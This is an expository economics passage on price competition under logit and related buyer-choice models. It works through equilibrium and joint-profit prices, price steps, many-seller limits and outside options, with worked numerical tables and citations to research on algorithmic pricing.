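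| Common price | Δ | Gain by the formula | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.80 | −0.45 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| 11.35 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 11.75 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| 12.50 | 1.25 | 100 | 109 |

Even at 12.50, the approximation is only about 8% too low. It also explains why the break-even cut in the earlier table is close to twice the best cut when R is 1.1, since a parabola has the same height at equal distances on either side of its peak.

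The gain from undercutting depends on the square of Δ, so halving the distance from equilibrium reduces the gain to a quarter. But the sellers' benefit from jointly holding a higher price is proportional to Δ. At a price of 11.35, each of the five sellers earns 270 instead of the equilibrium 250, and the most profitable undercut adds only 0.65.

Even a small cost of changing prices would therefore stop undercutting near the equilibrium. If new price labels cost 1 unit of money, a seller would gain nothing by changing its price when the common price is within about 0.125 of 11.25.

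### Prices that move in steps

Real prices move in cents or larger units, and simulations usually give sellers a short list of prices to choose from. Suppose prices must be multiples of a step t, so the smallest possible cut is t. A common price can then be an equilibrium even though a cut smaller than t would raise a seller's profit.

Because the profit curve has a single peak, a seller that loses by cutting one step also loses by cutting several, and the same is true of rises. A common price is thus an equilibrium if neither a cut of t nor a rise of t pays. Using the two conditions above with d = t and r = t, and solving each for the margin, gives

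[N/(N − 1)]·t/(e^(t/μ) − 1) ≤ m ≤ [N/(N − 1)]·t/(1 − e^(−t/μ))

A seller gains by raising its price one step when the margin is below the lower limit, and by cutting its price one step when the margin is above the upper limit. The fraction t/(1 − e^(−t/μ)) exceeds t/(e^(t/μ) − 1) by exactly t for any μ, so the band of equilibrium margins is tN/(N − 1) wide.

The band always contains m*, but m* may not be a price the sellers can charge. The table shows the band for five sellers with μ = 1 and a unit cost of 10.

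| Price step t | Band of common prices | Equilibrium prices within it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.244 to 11.256 | 11.25 |
| 0.10 | 11.189 to 11.314 | 11.20 and 11.30 |
| 0.50 | 10.963 to 11.588 | 11.00 and 11.50 |
| 1.00 | 10.727 to 11.977 | 11.00 |

When prices move in steps of 0.50, five sellers can hold a price of 11.50 and earn 300 each, because a seller that cuts to 11.00 earns only 292. If prices could take any value, a seller would cut to about 11.30 and earn 304.

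The band is wider than one step, so it contains at least one possible price. With three or more sellers, it is at most one and a half steps wide and holds one or two prices. With two sellers, it is two steps wide and always holds at least two. For example, two sellers with a unit cost of 10 and μ = 2 both charge 14 in equilibrium when prices can take any value. If prices must be whole numbers, 14 and 15 are both equilibria. When both sellers charge 15 and split 100 buyers, each earns 250, and a seller that cuts to 14 earns 249.

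As μ approaches zero, the lower limit goes to zero and the upper limit to tN/(N − 1), the band for Bertrand's market with identical goods. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) works this case out directly. If N sellers all charge k steps above cost, each earns k/N steps per buyer, and a seller that undercuts by one step earns k − 1, so undercutting does not pay when k is at most N/(N − 1). Equilibrium prices therefore extend up to two steps above cost with two sellers, but only one step with three or more.

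The cost need not be a multiple of the step. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) discusses a market in which two sellers have a cost of 2 and choose among 100 evenly spaced prices, and the lowest price wins every buyer. The market has two equilibria, at prices of 2.0282 and 2.1291, so the step is 0.1009. The next price, 2.2300, is more than two steps above cost, so undercutting it pays. The paper attributes the two equilibria to the spacing of the prices, which is consistent with the band.

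### Two sellers and the undercutting condition

For two sellers, the band also limits which prices a seller could sensibly charge. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* considers price lists whose gaps may be uneven but are never wider than t. It shows that if undercutting by one step pays against a rival who charges the same price, it also pays against any rival who charges less.

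In the example with whole-unit prices and μ = 2, suppose the sellers may charge any price from 10 to 20. A seller earns more at 19 than at 20 whatever the rival charges, so neither seller has a reason to charge 20. Once 20 is ruled out, 18 is always better than 19, and the same argument rules out every price above 15. Similar reasoning, starting from the lowest price, rules out 10, 11, 12 and 13, because a seller earns more by charging one unit more against any rival price that is still possible. Only 14 and 15 remain.

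The paper's market also lets buyers leave without buying, which can only narrow its band. The band is at most two steps wide, and exactly two when every buyer buys, as the formula above gives for N = 2. The equilibrium price for unrestricted prices lies in the band, so every remaining price is within two steps of it. When the steps are small compared with μ, that equilibrium price is near the middle of the band, and every remaining price is within about one step of it.

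An earlier paper uses a similar condition but makes a slip in the formula. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, consider two sellers with no costs who choose among the prices 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and they measure price sensitivity by τ, which is 1/μ. The published version leaves the logit proofs to the full version. There, Lemma B.1 states that undercutting a rival's price p by one step pays if p is above both 2/τ and

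2/(k(1 − e^(−τ)))

The step is 1/k, so the upper limit of the band in these symbols is

2/(k(1 − e^(−τ/k)))

The lemma's threshold is too low because it leaves out the k in the exponent. With k = 20 and τ = 20, the correct threshold is 0.158, but both of the lemma's conditions only require p to be above 0.10. If a seller facing a rival at 0.15 cuts its price from 0.15 to 0.10, its profit falls from 0.075 to 0.073, although the lemma implies a gain.

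The error carries over to a theorem that builds on the lemma. The theorem places every equilibrium price at most one step above the larger of the two thresholds, which gives a limit of 0.197 when k = 20 and τ = 13.6. But if both sellers charge 0.20, each earns 0.1000, while one seller would earn 0.0996 by cutting its price to 0.15 and 0.084 by raising it to 0.25. The price of 0.20 is therefore an equilibrium just above the limit.

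Restoring the missing k repairs the argument. At any price above the corrected threshold, a one-step cut raises a seller's profit against every rival price no higher than its own. So neither seller charges a price above the threshold in any equilibrium, even if the sellers choose their prices at random. Since x/(1 − e^(−x)) is less than 1 + x for any positive x, the corrected threshold is below 2/τ + 2/k.

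Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude from their theorem that equilibrium prices are at most a constant multiple of 1/k when τ grows at least in proportion to k. The corrected limit gives the same conclusion, because 2/τ is then also at most a constant multiple of 1/k. They use this conclusion to show that competitive prices in this market are close to zero, so prices near the maximum of 1 are far from competitive. Their results on how learning algorithms reach such high prices do not rely on the lemma and hold for every τ.

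## Many sellers and other choice rules

With more sellers, undercutting a high price earns a seller more. Under the logit rule, though, the equilibrium margin hardly falls once there are more than a few sellers. Under other choice rules, adding sellers can push the margin to zero, barely change it or even raise it.

### Very many sellers

The equilibrium margin μN/(N − 1) is 1.11μ with ten sellers and 1.01μ with a hundred. As N grows, it falls toward μ but never below it.

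A seller with a tiny share of a large market can multiply its sales many times before it runs out of buyers. The share ratio Φ(d) therefore approaches its upper limit e^(d/μ), and the profit ratio approaches

G(d) = (1 − d/m)·e^(d/μ)

The profit ratio is largest at d = m − μ, so the best reply is a margin of μ whatever the rivals charge. The ratio is then (μ/m)·e^(m/μ − 1). At a common margin of 3μ, it equals e²/3, or about 2.46. The table shows how the best cut from that margin changes with the number of sellers.

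| Sellers | Equilibrium margin | Best cut from 3μ | Profit ratio after the best cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00μ | 0.44μ | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.25μ | 1.18μ | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.11μ | 1.50μ | 1.66 |
| 100 | 1.01μ | 1.93μ | 2.32 |
| No limit | μ | 2μ | 2.46 |

Suppose a hundred sellers with a unit cost of 10 share 1,000 buyers, μ is 1 and everyone charges 13. Each seller has ten buyers and earns 30. If one seller cuts its price to 11.07, it gets 65 buyers and earns about 70. Each of its 99 rivals loses only about half a buyer, so they may not notice.

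### Any distribution of tastes

The logit rule follows from Gumbel-distributed tastes, but the test for a small cut works for any smooth distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a buyer's taste term for a seller is at most x, and let f be the corresponding density. At a common price, each buyer chooses the seller with the highest taste term. If one seller cuts its price by a small amount d, it gains the buyers whose taste term for their favourite rival exceeds their term for that seller by less than d.

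The best of the N − 1 rival taste terms is at most x with probability F(x)^(N−1), so its density is (N − 1)·f·F^(N−2). Multiplying by the density of the deviator's own taste term and adding up over all x gives the rate at which a cut wins buyers:

s′(0) = (N − 1)∫f²F^(N−2) dx

A small cut breaks even when the margin on the new buyers, m·s′(0), equals the loss on the old ones, 1/N. The equilibrium margin is therefore

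m* = 1 / [N(N − 1)∫f²F^(N−2) dx]

Perloff and Salop derived this formula. For Gumbel tastes, f equals e^(−x/μ)·F/μ. Substituting u = e^(−x/μ) turns the integral into (1/μ)∫u·e^(−Nu) du from zero to infinity, which is 1/(μN²). The formula then gives a margin of μN/(N − 1), as before. If tastes are uniform between 0 and 1, f is 1 and the integral is 1/(N − 1), so the margin is 1/N, which, unlike the logit margin, falls toward zero as N grows.

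If tastes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, integrating N(N − 1)∫f²F^(N−2) by parts shows that the equilibrium margin is σ divided by the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so the margin falls very slowly as N grows.

The next table compares five distributions, all with the same standard deviation as the Gumbel distribution, 1.28μ. Margins are given as multiples of μ. The Pareto distribution has a fat tail, meaning the chance that a taste term exceeds x falls only as a power of x, here as 1/x³.

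| Sellers | Uniform | Normal | Gumbel | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 2.27 | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 4.15 |

With two sellers, the margins under uniform, normal and Gumbel tastes are within 14% of one another. With a hundred, the normal margin is about half the Gumbel margin and the uniform margin is almost zero. The logit rule therefore approximates normal tastes reasonably well in a small market but overstates the margin in a large one.

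If a hundred sellers all have a margin of μ, no price cut pays under the logit rule. If tastes are instead uniform with the same standard deviation as under logit, a seller that cuts its price by 0.48μ raises its share from 1% to 11.8% and multiplies its profit by about six.

*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) derives the margin for a wide range of taste distributions when N is large. For normal tastes, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln N). Going from 10 sellers to 1,000 roughly halves it, and with a million sellers it is still about a third of what it is with ten. For Pareto tastes, the margin grows with the number of sellers. It also grows without limit for lognormal tastes, whose tail is thinner than the Pareto's but fatter than the exponential's.

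### Buyers who are nearly indifferent

These differences arise from how strongly each buyer prefers their favourite seller to their second favourite. A small price cut wins only buyers who were nearly indifferent between their favourite and the seller that cut, so the margin is low when there are many such buyers.

When tastes have an upper bound, adding sellers brings each buyer's top choices closer together, just below that bound. With tastes uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap between a buyer's favourite and the runner-up is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.10 with nine sellers and 0.01 with 99. Perloff and Salop describe this as many "near ties" among brands, and prove that with bounded tastes the equilibrium price approaches cost as the number of sellers grows. Normal tastes have no upper bound, but their density falls so fast at high values that the price still approaches cost, though far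 more slowly.

With Gumbel tastes, a buyer's favourite seller leads the runner-up by Nμ·ln(N/(N − 1)) on average. This lead is 1.39μ with two sellers and falls toward μ as N grows. Adding sellers gives buyers better favourites, but the gap to the runner-up never closes. With exponential tastes, the average lead and the equilibrium margin are the same for any number of sellers. With fat-tailed tastes, the lead grows with N, because among a thousand sellers there is often one that a buyer likes far more than the rest.

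Gabaix and colleagues describe sellers as if each assumed it was a buyer's favourite and charged for its lead over the next best seller. When N is large, this gives the right margin if tastes are uniform, normal, Gumbel or exponential, but is off by a constant factor if they are Pareto.

A common price is known to be an equilibrium when the logarithm of the taste density is concave, as it is for the uniform, normal, Gumbel and exponential distributions but not the Pareto. For fat-tailed distributions, Gabaix and colleagues show only that a small move away from the common price lowers a seller's profit when there are many sellers. They could not find general conditions that rule out a profitable large move.

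Margins in some real markets seem to stay high despite competition. Gabaix and colleagues cite work by Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson on US mutual funds, whose markups exceeded 1% of assets in most fund classes, even those with hundreds of competing funds. They add that their model of identical sellers offers only a possible explanation, since real funds differ in price and quality.

Competition is also weaker when buyers compare only a few of the sellers. Perloff and Salop show that if each buyer knows only k sellers, chosen at random, the equilibrium price is the same as in a market with k sellers. Under the logit rule, the profit ratio G(d) is also the same at every d. With a hundred sellers at a common margin of 3μ, one seller could raise its profit by up to 132% by undercutting the rest if buyers compared them all, but by at most 16% if each buyer compared three.

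Sellers may also influence how strongly buyers respond to price. In the online appendix, Gabaix and colleagues let each seller pay to widen the spread of buyers' tastes for its product, by making it either more distinctive or more confusing. When tastes have no upper bound, extra spread becomes more valuable as the number of rivals grows, because each sale then depends on a buyer liking the product exceptionally well. Competition can therefore give sellers more reason to confuse buyers.

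### When buyers compare price ratios

Under the logit rule, a price difference of 1 has the same effect whether the prices are 2 and 3 or 102 and 103. A different rule makes choice probabilities depend on price ratios:

sᵢ = pᵢ^(−β) / [p₁^(−β) + … + p_N^(−β)]

Since p^(−β) equals exp(−β ln p), this is softmax applied to the logarithm of price. Buyers respond more strongly to price when β is larger. If β is 2, a seller that charges half as much as another wins four times as many buyers.

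For a small change around a common price p, this rule behaves like the logit rule with μ = p/β. Substituting that into m* = μN/(N − 1) gives the equilibrium condition

(p − c)/p = N/(β(N − 1))

The left-hand side is the margin as a fraction of the price, which is always below 1 when the cost is positive. A finite equilibrium price therefore exists only if β(N − 1) is greater than N. The table shows the equilibrium price for β = 2.

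| Sellers | (p − c)/p | Equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4c |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3c |
| 5 | 5/8 | 2.67c |
| 10 | 5/9 | 2.25c |
| No limit | 1/2 | 2c |

With two sellers, each always wants to charge more than the other. The best reply to a rival's price q is c + √(c² + q²), where c is the cost. If the cost is 10 and the rival charges 14, the best reply is 27.2. The rival's best reply to that is 39.0, and prices keep rising by more than 10 at each step until they reach an upper limit.

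This rule also changes how costs affect prices. With three sellers and β = 2, a cost increase of 1 raises the equilibrium price by 4, compared with 1 under the logit rule.

Undercutting a very high price is also much less rewarding under the ratio rule. Under the logit rule, a cut of a few times μ wins most of the market, and if the price is high enough, that cut is only a small part of the seller's margin. Under the ratio rule, winning the same buyers takes the same percentage cut at any price. For β = 2, the best cut multiplies profit by at most N/(2√(N − 1)). With three sellers, that is a gain of at most 6.1%, even if they charge a thousand times their cost.

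The lack of an equilibrium for two sellers depends on the assumption that each buyer buys one unit at any price. Gabaix and colleagues also analyze a model, due to Michael Sattinger, in which buyers compare price ratios but spend a fixed sum of money, so a cheaper seller also sells more units to each buyer it wins. With Gumbel tastes, the margin as a fraction of cost, rather than of price, equals N/(β(N − 1)). For β = 2, two sellers would charge 2c and three would charge 1.75c.

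### An inverse-square rule in use

OpenRouter, a service that sends requests for AI models to the companies that host them, uses the ratio rule with β = 2. Several providers often offer the same model at different prices. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, the service by default prefers providers without significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picks one of the lowest-cost providers at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, and keeps the others as fallbacks. A provider charging $1 per million tokens (the units of text that models process) is nine times as likely to receive a request as one charging $3.

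The length of a request doesn't depend on which host serves it, so the assumption of one unit per buyer fits reasonably well. If three providers with a cost of $1 per million tokens received all their requests this way, the formula would give an equilibrium price of $4. The procedure differs from the formula in that only the lowest-priced providers enter the draw, so one that raises its price too far may drop out. This could give even two providers a reason not to raise prices indefinitely.

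Not every request follows the default. Customers can set their own order of providers, and OpenRouter sends requests that use tools, such as a web search, through a separate step that ranks providers by quality first. Customers can also ask for the lowest price every time, as Bertrand's buyers do, and even a few such customers change the incentive to undercut. If a tenth of requests always went to the cheapest provider, one of the three providers charging $4 could cut its price by a cent, win all of those requests and raise its profit by about 20%.

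The providers also differ. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent test tasks to competing providers of six openly available models. Prices for the same model differed by up to 8.8 times. More expensive providers were consistently faster, but price was a poor guide to accuracy. On multi-step maths problems, providers of one model scored from 40% to 75%. List prices mostly stayed the same over 43 days, although providers that adjusted often could respond to each other's cuts. A router that chooses only by price and outages treats these providers as closer substitutes than they are.

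### Buyers who differ in price sensitivity

The most common objection to the logit rule is that it mispredicts where a seller's new buyers come from. Under the rule, a price cut doesn't change the odds that a buyer chooses one rival over another, so the seller takes buyers from all its rivals in proportion to their shares. But real buyers differ in how much they care about price, so a discount seller that cuts its price should mostly take buyers from other discount sellers.

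Zetenyi and Beckford's *Logit or Leave It?* describes an antitrust case over Google's app store in which this objection came up. The plaintiffs' expert used a formula based on the logit rule, and Google's expert pointed to three apps in the education category. The language app Rosetta Stone had under 5% of the category, its competitor Duolingo about 15%, and a plant-identification app about 20%. Under the logit rule, if Rosetta Stone raised its price, more of its users would move to the plant app than to Duolingo. In 2023 the judge excluded the analysis by the plaintiffs' expert.

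Logit assumes that a price cut draws buyers from rivals in proportion to their shares. This is harmless when identical sellers start at a common price. Every rival then has the same share and the same mix of buyers, so each loses the same number of buyers to the cut under any choice rule that treats the sellers alike. But differences in buyers' price sensitivity still affect how many buyers the cut wins.

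In the mixed logit model, each buyer follows a logit rule with their own scale, and a seller's share is the average probability of choosing that seller over all buyers. McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that mixed logit models can come arbitrarily close to any model in which buyers choose the option with the highest random utility.

The effect of a small cut depends on the buyers' scales only through the average of 1/μ. If no large price change pays, the equilibrium margin is given by the earlier formula with μ replaced by one over that average. For example, if half the buyers have a scale of 2/3 and half a scale of 2, the average of 1/μ is 1, so the equilibrium margin is the same as if every buyer had a scale of 1. The table compares these two markets when the common margin is 3.

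| Sellers | Gain from the best cut, same scale for all | Gain from the best cut, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 36% | 37% |
| 10 | 66% | 76% |
| 100 | 132% | 228% |
| No limit | 146% | 304% |

With many sellers, a deep cut attracts many price-sensitive buyers. In the market with a hundred sellers and 1,000 buyers, each seller starts with five buyers from each group. A seller that makes the best cut ends up with about 96 of the sensitive buyers and 14 of the others. With two sellers, the one that cuts its price starts with half of the sensitive buyers and soon wins most of the rest, so the mixture of buyers adds nothing.

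Mixed logit can still restrict how demand responds to price. *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models* (Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when products have small shares, the usual versions make the response of demand to a product's own price depend almost entirely on that price. Demand for two products at the same price then responds in nearly the same way, even if one has a close substitute and the other has none. Letting buyers' price sensitivity vary together with their other tastes avoids this, but only one of 25 recent papers in leading economics journals estimated that relationship freely.

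Goldszmidt and colleagues also tested these models on toothpaste sales, using prices that a large US retailer had randomized in more than 4,000 stores. Even the versions that included the link could not reproduce the differences in price response among similarly priced products. For a seller deciding whether to undercut, this error matters more than an error in rivals' losses, because the decision depends on the seller's own sales.

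Werden, Froeb and Tardiff (1996) defend the logit rule in *The Use of the Logit Model in Applied Industrial Organization*, arguing that simulating a merger with a model of this type is far superior to traditional methods. Zetenyi and Beckford recommend testing whether the assumption of constant odds holds in the market being studied. One test is to remove an option from the data and check whether the estimates change. Another approach is to rerun the analysis with a mixed or nested logit model and see whether the answer is materially different. In the example with two groups of buyers, the answer is almost the same with five sellers, but with a hundred the plain logit rule misses a large part of the gain from undercutting.

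## Buyers who can walk away: the standard test market

In the simplest market, every buyer buys from one of the sellers, whatever the prices. Real buyers can usually do without the product or spend their money on something else, which economists call the outside option. This option changes the incentive to undercut, because a seller who cuts its price also wins buyers who would otherwise have bought from none of the sellers.

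### An extra choice in the logit rule

Let a be the quality of each seller's product and a₀ the quality of the outside option, both measured in money. A seller that charges pᵢ has the weight exp((a − pᵢ)/μ), and the outside option has the weight exp(a₀/μ). A seller's win probability is again its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

sᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − p_N)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

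The share of buyers who buy nothing, s₀, has the same denominator and exp(a₀/μ) on top.

Dividing every weight by exp(a/μ) leaves the shares unchanged and gives each seller its old weight, exp(−pᵢ/μ). The outside option then has the weight exp(−(a − a₀)/μ), so it acts like another seller with a fixed price of a − a₀. If a₀ is very low, that price is so high that almost nobody chooses the outside option, and the shares are nearly the same as in the simplest market.

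Researchers most often test pricing software on the version of this market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The paper sets a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, with two sellers in the main experiment and three or four in others. The outside option is therefore equivalent to a seller that always charges 2, twice the unit cost.

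*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* calls this kind of market the standard benchmark for research on algorithmic collusion. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 overview of the field, says most of the literature uses the classic Bertrand model, in which the cheapest seller wins every buyer.

### Where the new buyers come from

Suppose three sellers in this market all charge 2. Every option, including buying nothing, has the weight exp(0) = 1, so each gets 25% of the buyers. If one seller cuts its price to 1.80, its weight rises to 2.23 and its share to 42.6%. The other three options keep a weight of 1, and their shares fall to 19.1% each. The seller gains 5.9 points from each rival and the same from people who would not have bought. Total sales rise from 75% to 81% of buyers.

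A price cut takes the same fraction of buyers from every other option because the odds between those options stay constant. Of the seller's new buyers, a fraction s₀/(1 − s) would otherwise have bought nothing, where s is the seller's share before the cut.

The profit ratio for a cut d from a common margin m is now

G(d) = (1 − d/m) / [s + (1 − s)e^(−d/μ)]

This is the formula for the simplest market with s in place of 1/N. A seller with 20% of the buyers gains the same from a given cut whether it has four rivals and everyone buys, or three rivals and 20% of the buyers buy nothing.

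At any common price, the outside option makes undercutting more attractive, because each seller starts with a smaller share and has more buyers to win. If two sellers with μ = 0.25 and a unit cost of 1 both charge 1.925, the best undercut raises a seller's profit by 8% when every buyer must buy and by 22% with the outside option.

### The equilibrium price

The best-reply condition from the simplest market still holds, so the equilibrium margin is

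m = μ/(1 − s)

When every buyer buys, s is 1/N and the margin is μN/(N − 1), as before. With an outside option, s is below 1/N, so the margin is smaller.

The share now depends on the price itself, since some buyers leave when all the sellers charge more. At a common price p it is

s = 1 / [N + e^((p − a + a₀)/μ)]

The price therefore appears on both sides of the equation for the margin. With two or more sellers, no explicit formula gives the price, even with the Lambert function, but it is easy to compute numerically. As p rises, the left-hand side, p − c, rises and the right-hand side falls, because s falls, so the two sides are equal at exactly one price. A seller can increase its profit with a small cut when p is above that price, or with a small rise when p is below it.

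The outside option also removes the equilibrium in which all sellers charge an infinite price. Morrow and Skerlos prove that no price can be infinite in equilibrium if buyers can leave and a higher price deters them strongly enough, as it does here.

### The joint-profit price

Suppose the sellers agree on a common price to maximize their total profit. If every buyer has to buy, total sales are fixed, so raising the price by 1 always adds 1 to the profit per buyer, and no finite price is best. With an outside option, a higher common price drives some buyers away.

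Total sales are a share 1 − s₀ of the buyers. When all the sellers raise their prices together, this share falls at the rate s₀(1 − s₀)/μ per unit of price. A small rise then stops paying when the common margin reaches

m = μ/s₀

A seller acting alone loses buyers both to its rivals and to the outside option, so its margin depends on 1 − s. Sellers acting together lose buyers only to the outside option, so their margin depends on the smaller share s₀ and is higher. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* derives both conditions for two sellers and writes s₀ as 1 − 2s.

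Unlike the equilibrium price, the joint-profit price has an explicit formula, because the sellers act like one firm facing a rival whose price never moves. Let V be the number of people who buy divided by the number who don't. Then the best common margin is μ(1 + V), where

V = W(N·e^((a − a₀ − c)/μ − 1))

and W is the Lambert function. Total profit per buyer in the market is μV, which the sellers split equally.

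### Prices, profits and temptation

The table shows results for a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. Profits are per seller and per buyer in the market. The last three columns describe one seller undercutting while the others keep the joint-profit price.

| Sellers | Equilibrium price | Profit | Joint-profit price | Profit | Best undercut | Profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 1.662 | 0.412 | 22% |
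| 3 | 1.370 | 0.120 | 2.000 | 0.250 | 1.624 | 0.374 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.331 | 0.081 | 2.054 | 0.201 | 1.605 | 0.355 | 77% |

Calvano and colleagues put the margin in the two-seller market at about 47% of unit cost in equilibrium and about twice that under full collusion.

In equilibrium, the outside option matters very little. With two sellers, 5.7% of buyers buy nothing, and with four, 1.7%. Equilibrium prices are therefore close to those sellers would charge if everyone had to buy, which are 1.500 with two sellers, 1.375 with three and 1.333 with four. At the price that maximizes joint profit, about a quarter of buyers buy nothing, and between 29% and 43% of the buyers an undercutting seller gains come from this group.

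The gain in the last column lasts for one period. Whether it tempts a seller in practice depends on how rivals respond afterwards.

### The row for three sellers

The numbers for three sellers are the easiest to check by hand.

The joint-profit price is 2. At that price every option has the same weight, so s₀ is 0.25 and μ/s₀ is 0.25/0.25 = 1, which equals the margin, 2 − 1. Each seller serves a quarter of the buyers at this margin and earns 0.25.

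For the equilibrium price, start with the share each seller would have if everyone bought, which is one third:

1. A share of 1/3 gives a margin of 0.25/(2/3) = 0.375 and a price of 1.375.
2. At that price each seller's weight is exp(0.625/0.25) = 12.18, and its share is 12.18/(3 × 12.18 + 1) = 0.3245.
3. This share gives a margin of 0.25/0.6755 = 0.3701.
4. Repeating the last two steps gives 0.3702, and the margin then stops changing.

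The equilibrium price is therefore 1.370. Each seller earns 0.3702 × 0.3246 = 0.120, less than half its profit at a common price of 2.

For the best undercut, the two rivals stay at 2 and have a weight of 1 each, as does the outside option. If the deviator charges x, the odds that a buyer chooses it are w = exp((2 − x)/0.25)/3. Its best margin is μ/(1 − s) = 0.25(1 + w), so x = 1 + 0.25(1 + w). Substituting this for x turns the exponent into 3 − w, which gives

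w·e^w = e³/3 = 6.695

The Lambert function gives w = 1.498. The deviator's best margin is 0.25 × 2.498 = 0.624, so its price is 1.624 and its share is 1.498/2.498 = 60%. Its profit is 0.374, about 50% more than 0.25.

Much deeper cuts are also profitable. The earlier formula for the break-even cut, μRz, works here with m(1 − s)/μ in place of R. At the joint-profit price, m(1 − s)/μ is 1 × 0.75/0.25 = 3, which gives a z of 0.94. A seller can therefore cut its price by up to 0.705, to 1.295, before its profit falls below 0.25. That price is below the equilibrium price.

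### A check with four sellers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same market with four sellers, each run by a language model. The equilibrium price is 1.331, with a profit of 0.0815 per seller, and the joint-profit price is 2.054, with a profit of 0.2011 per seller. All four figures agree with the table.

Lee also reports that if one seller undercuts to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the joint-profit price, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. The logit rule gives the same numbers. At 1.50 the undercutting seller's weight is e² = 7.39, each rival's is 0.804 and the outside option's is 1, for a total of 10.80. The undercutting seller therefore wins 68.4% of buyers at a margin of 0.50 and earns 0.342. Each rival keeps 7.4% at a margin of 1.054 and earns 0.079.

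Cutting the price to 1.50 instead of 1.605, the most profitable undercut, lowers the deviator's profit from 0.355 to 0.342 and each rival's from 0.103 to 0.079.

### Why more sellers pull the two prices apart

Adding sellers lowers the equilibrium price because each seller then has a smaller share s. When a seller with few buyers cuts its price, it loses margin on few existing sales and has many buyers left to win. As s shrinks, the margin μ/(1 − s) falls toward μ, so the equilibrium price falls toward 1.25.

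The joint-profit price rises with the number of sellers because buyers with more sellers to choose from tend to like their favourite more. With Gumbel tastes, N sellers at a common price attract as many buyers as a single seller whose quality is higher by μ ln N. Going from two sellers to four is equivalent to raising that single seller's quality by 0.173. The joint-profit price rises by about three quarters of that, from 1.925 to 2.054, and the share of buyers who buy nothing falls from 27.0% to 23.7%.

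Whether this rise is realistic depends on what a new seller adds. If it only resells goods that buyers could already get elsewhere, it is hard to see why the group should sell more. Logit still predicts a rise because it treats each seller as a separate option, just as it overpredicts bus travel when identical buses come in two colours. If the randomness in the model represents mistakes, adding identical sellers makes buyers less likely to keep their money.

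The gain from undercutting grows with the number of sellers mainly because the joint profit is split more ways. At the joint-profit price, four sellers have 19% of the buyers each, while two have 36% each, so a seller with three rivals can increase its sales by a larger factor. Lowering the quality of the four products by 0.173 each removes the effect of extra variety, because together they are then as attractive as the original two. The joint-profit price is then 1.925 again, but the gain from the best undercut is 63%, compared with 22% for two sellers. At the original quality, the joint-profit price is higher, so each new buyer brings in more profit and the gain rises to 77%. With ten sellers, the equilibrium price is 1.278, the joint-profit price is 2.233, and the best undercut more than triples a seller's profit.

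But a new seller lowers the joint-profit price if it stays outside the agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* adds a third seller to the two-seller market and draws its price at random from a narrow range around 1.473, the original equilibrium price. This lowers the equilibrium price of the other two to 1.389. If the third seller charges 1.473, the price that maximizes the other two sellers' joint profit falls from 1.925 to about 1.56, because they lose buyers to a cheap rival as well as to the outside option. The gain from undercutting this joint price is only about 9%.

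### Stronger and weaker outside options

The table below varies a₀ for two sellers and keeps the other parameters the same.

| Outside quality a₀ | Acts like a seller charging | Equilibrium price | Joint-profit price | Gain from the best undercut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.307 | 1.366 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.400 | 1.594 | 10% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% |
| −1 | 3.00 | 1.499 | 2.729 | 42% |
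| No outside option | – | 1.500 | no limit | – |

When a₀ is 1, buying nothing is as attractive as buying the product at cost. Two sellers can gain little by acting together, and neither gains much by undercutting the other. As the outside option gets worse, the equilibrium price barely changes but the joint-profit price keeps rising. An outside option makes undercutting more rewarding at any given price, but it also lowers the price the sellers would choose together, and in this table the second effect is larger.

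Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, run the two-seller market with unit costs of 1 and 0.8. The lower cost raises each seller's profit from 0.22 to 0.24 in equilibrium and from 0.34 to 0.41 at the joint-profit price. Luo and colleagues argue that lower costs also make undercutting more attractive, and according to the formulas the gain from the best undercut does rise, from 22% to 27%.

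### Scores and price lists

Researchers measure how far sellers have moved from competition on a scale that runs from the equilibrium price to the joint-profit price. Calvano and colleagues define the profit gain as the sellers' average profit minus the equilibrium profit, divided by the profit at the joint-profit price minus the equilibrium profit. It is 0% in equilibrium and 100% at the joint-profit price. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) use the same measure in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, while *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* makes the same calculation with prices.

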